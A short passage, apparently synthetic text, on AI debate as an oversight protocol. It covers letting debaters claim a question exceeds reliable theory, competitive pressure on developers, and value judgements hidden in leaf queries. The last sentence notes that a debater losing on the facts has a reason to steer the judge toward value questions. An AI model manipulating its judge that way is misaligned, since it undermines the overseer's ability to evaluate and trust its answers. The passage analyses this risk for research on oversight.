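A possible compromise is to let debaters argue that a question lies outside the range where current theories are reliable. Human judges may find that claim easier to evaluate than a better theory. This limits what people can use the system for, even if the system knows more. Developers can accept that limit only if they don't need perfect answers to keep up with competitors.

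The first side is right that a protocol cannot supply values that the judge doesn't have. But even if the top-level question of a debate excludes questions of value, they can still appear in the leaf queries. Whether a study's flaw is serious enough to discard it depends partly on how bad it would be to rely on a wrong result. A debate about whether a contract is safe can depend on whether three disputes in 100 are too many, and a debater who is losing on the facts has a reason to steer the debate toward that question.
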